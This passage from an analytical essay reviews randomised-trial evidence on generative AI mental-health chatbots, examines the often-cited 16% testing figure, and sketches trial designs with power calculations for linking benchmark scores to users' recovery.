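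Limbic's recovery figures also look too good compared with the pooled effects. If recovery means falling below a cut-off on a symptom scale and symptoms follow a bell curve, a rise in recovery from 33% to 52% corresponds to a difference in symptoms of about 0.5 standard deviations. That would mean more exposure to one component of an app helps more than a whole chatbot does in any row of the table. An unusually good component might have that effect, but user motivation more likely explains much of the gap.

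Yesil also reports that generative chatbots seemed more empathetic than rule-based ones, which follow a script, and kept people more engaged. But they had no advantage in therapeutic alliance over other conversational programs. People's negative feelings eased moderately, but positive feelings did not improve significantly. CounselingEval's simulated clients showed the opposite pattern after a session with CAMEL, gaining more in positive affect than they lost in negative affect. The simulated clients may be responding differently from the people in these trials, although a single session is not directly comparable to several weeks of use.

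Most of the trials have weaknesses that could make chatbots look better than they are. Fourteen of the 20 trials of generative AI had a high risk of bias, as did 35 of the 39 in the review by Sohn and colleagues. Participants nearly always know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and they usually rate their own symptoms. Sohn and colleagues also found signs that trials with disappointing results on depression had gone unpublished. But they found the largest effects in people with clinical or near-clinical symptoms, so trials of mildly distressed volunteers may underestimate how much chatbots can help patients.

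Few trials follow people for more than three months. SmarterArticles cites a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at three months. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a more recent study in which giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year. However, mothers who had access may not have used it, and *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) describes it as a health chatbot, so counselling may not have been its main purpose.

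### How many chatbots have had a trial

People often say that only 16% of LLM chatbots for mental health have been properly tested to see whether they work. According to SmarterArticles, the figure comes from a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* by Hua and colleagues. The review covered 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 and sorted them into three stages, based on whether they tested the technology, whether people would use it, or whether symptoms improved. Of the studies of LLM chatbots, 16% tested whether symptoms improved and 77% were at the earliest stage. Across all chatbots, including older scripted ones, 47% of studies tested whether symptoms improved.

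The 16% is therefore a share of published studies. The share among chatbots in use is probably lower, because the count leaves out apps that nobody has studied. However, the review stops at 2024, and trials have become more common since. Xiong, Sui and colleagues found 12 randomised trials for a 2025 review of generative chatbots, and the review Yesil describes has 20. The two reviews may have had different criteria, so the difference may not all be growth.

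Even a good trial may be hard to connect with a benchmark score. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which used closed models without giving enough detail to identify the version. A benchmark score applies only to one version of a model with one set of instructions. Flathers and colleagues found that a newer model can score lower than its predecessor, so we can't use a score for "ChatGPT" from one year to judge the chatbot that people used in a trial the year before.

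### A trial that would connect scores with recovery

None of the trials described here compared several LLM counsellors chosen for their different benchmark scores. Limbic's experiment came close, since it had scores for plain models, layered models and therapists, but its recovery figures came from a different group of people. To test whether benchmark scores are related to recovery, a trial could randomly assign people to one of, say, 12 counsellors, all in the same app with the same reminders. Some counsellors should score high for warmth and low for exploration, and others the reverse. If all 12 came from the top of the rankings, they might be too alike for the trial to detect a relationship.

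Researchers would run the benchmarks first and then keep every model and prompt unchanged until the trial ended. They would measure the therapeutic alliance in the first week or two, before most people had improved, and symptoms at the start, at the end and some months later. The results would include everyone, even people who stopped after one session, because otherwise a counsellor that drove away its most depressed users would look more effective than it was.

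The number of counsellors matters as much as the number of users. With 12 counsellors, a rank correlation between benchmark score and average improvement has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.89 for the six models in MindVoyager. Each average also has to be precise. Suppose the counsellors' true average effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where the standard deviation between individual users is 1. With 400 users per counsellor, the random error in each average would be 1/√400 = 0.05. About 80% of the variation between the averages would then be real, since 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.8. Such a study would need 4,800 people and would still detect only a fairly strong relationship. Limbic's analysis covered 8,920 users, so a company with a popular app could recruit enough people.

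A simpler trial could test exploration directly. Chiu and colleagues found that a single instruction nearly doubled how often GPT-4 asked about a client's experiences, so researchers could use one model with four different prompts:

| | Explores before advising | Advises straight away |
|---|---|---|
| **Very warm** | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| **Polite but plain** | Prompt C | Prompt D |

Comparing A and C with B and D would show whether exploration helps, and comparing A and B with C and D would show whether warmth does. A comparison needs about 2 × (2.8 / *d*)² people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. That is 392 per side (784 in all) if *d* is 0.2, and 1,568 per side (3,136 in all) if *d* is 0.1. Everyone counts in both comparisons, so testing warmth as well as exploration takes no extra people.

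The smaller difference is more realistic to plan for, since a whole chatbot improves depression by only about 0.2 to 0.4 in the pooled trials. The researchers would also have to read some transcripts before looking at symptoms. If the model with prompt A asked more questions but never followed up on the answers, a lack of benefit would show only that asking more questions doesn't help.
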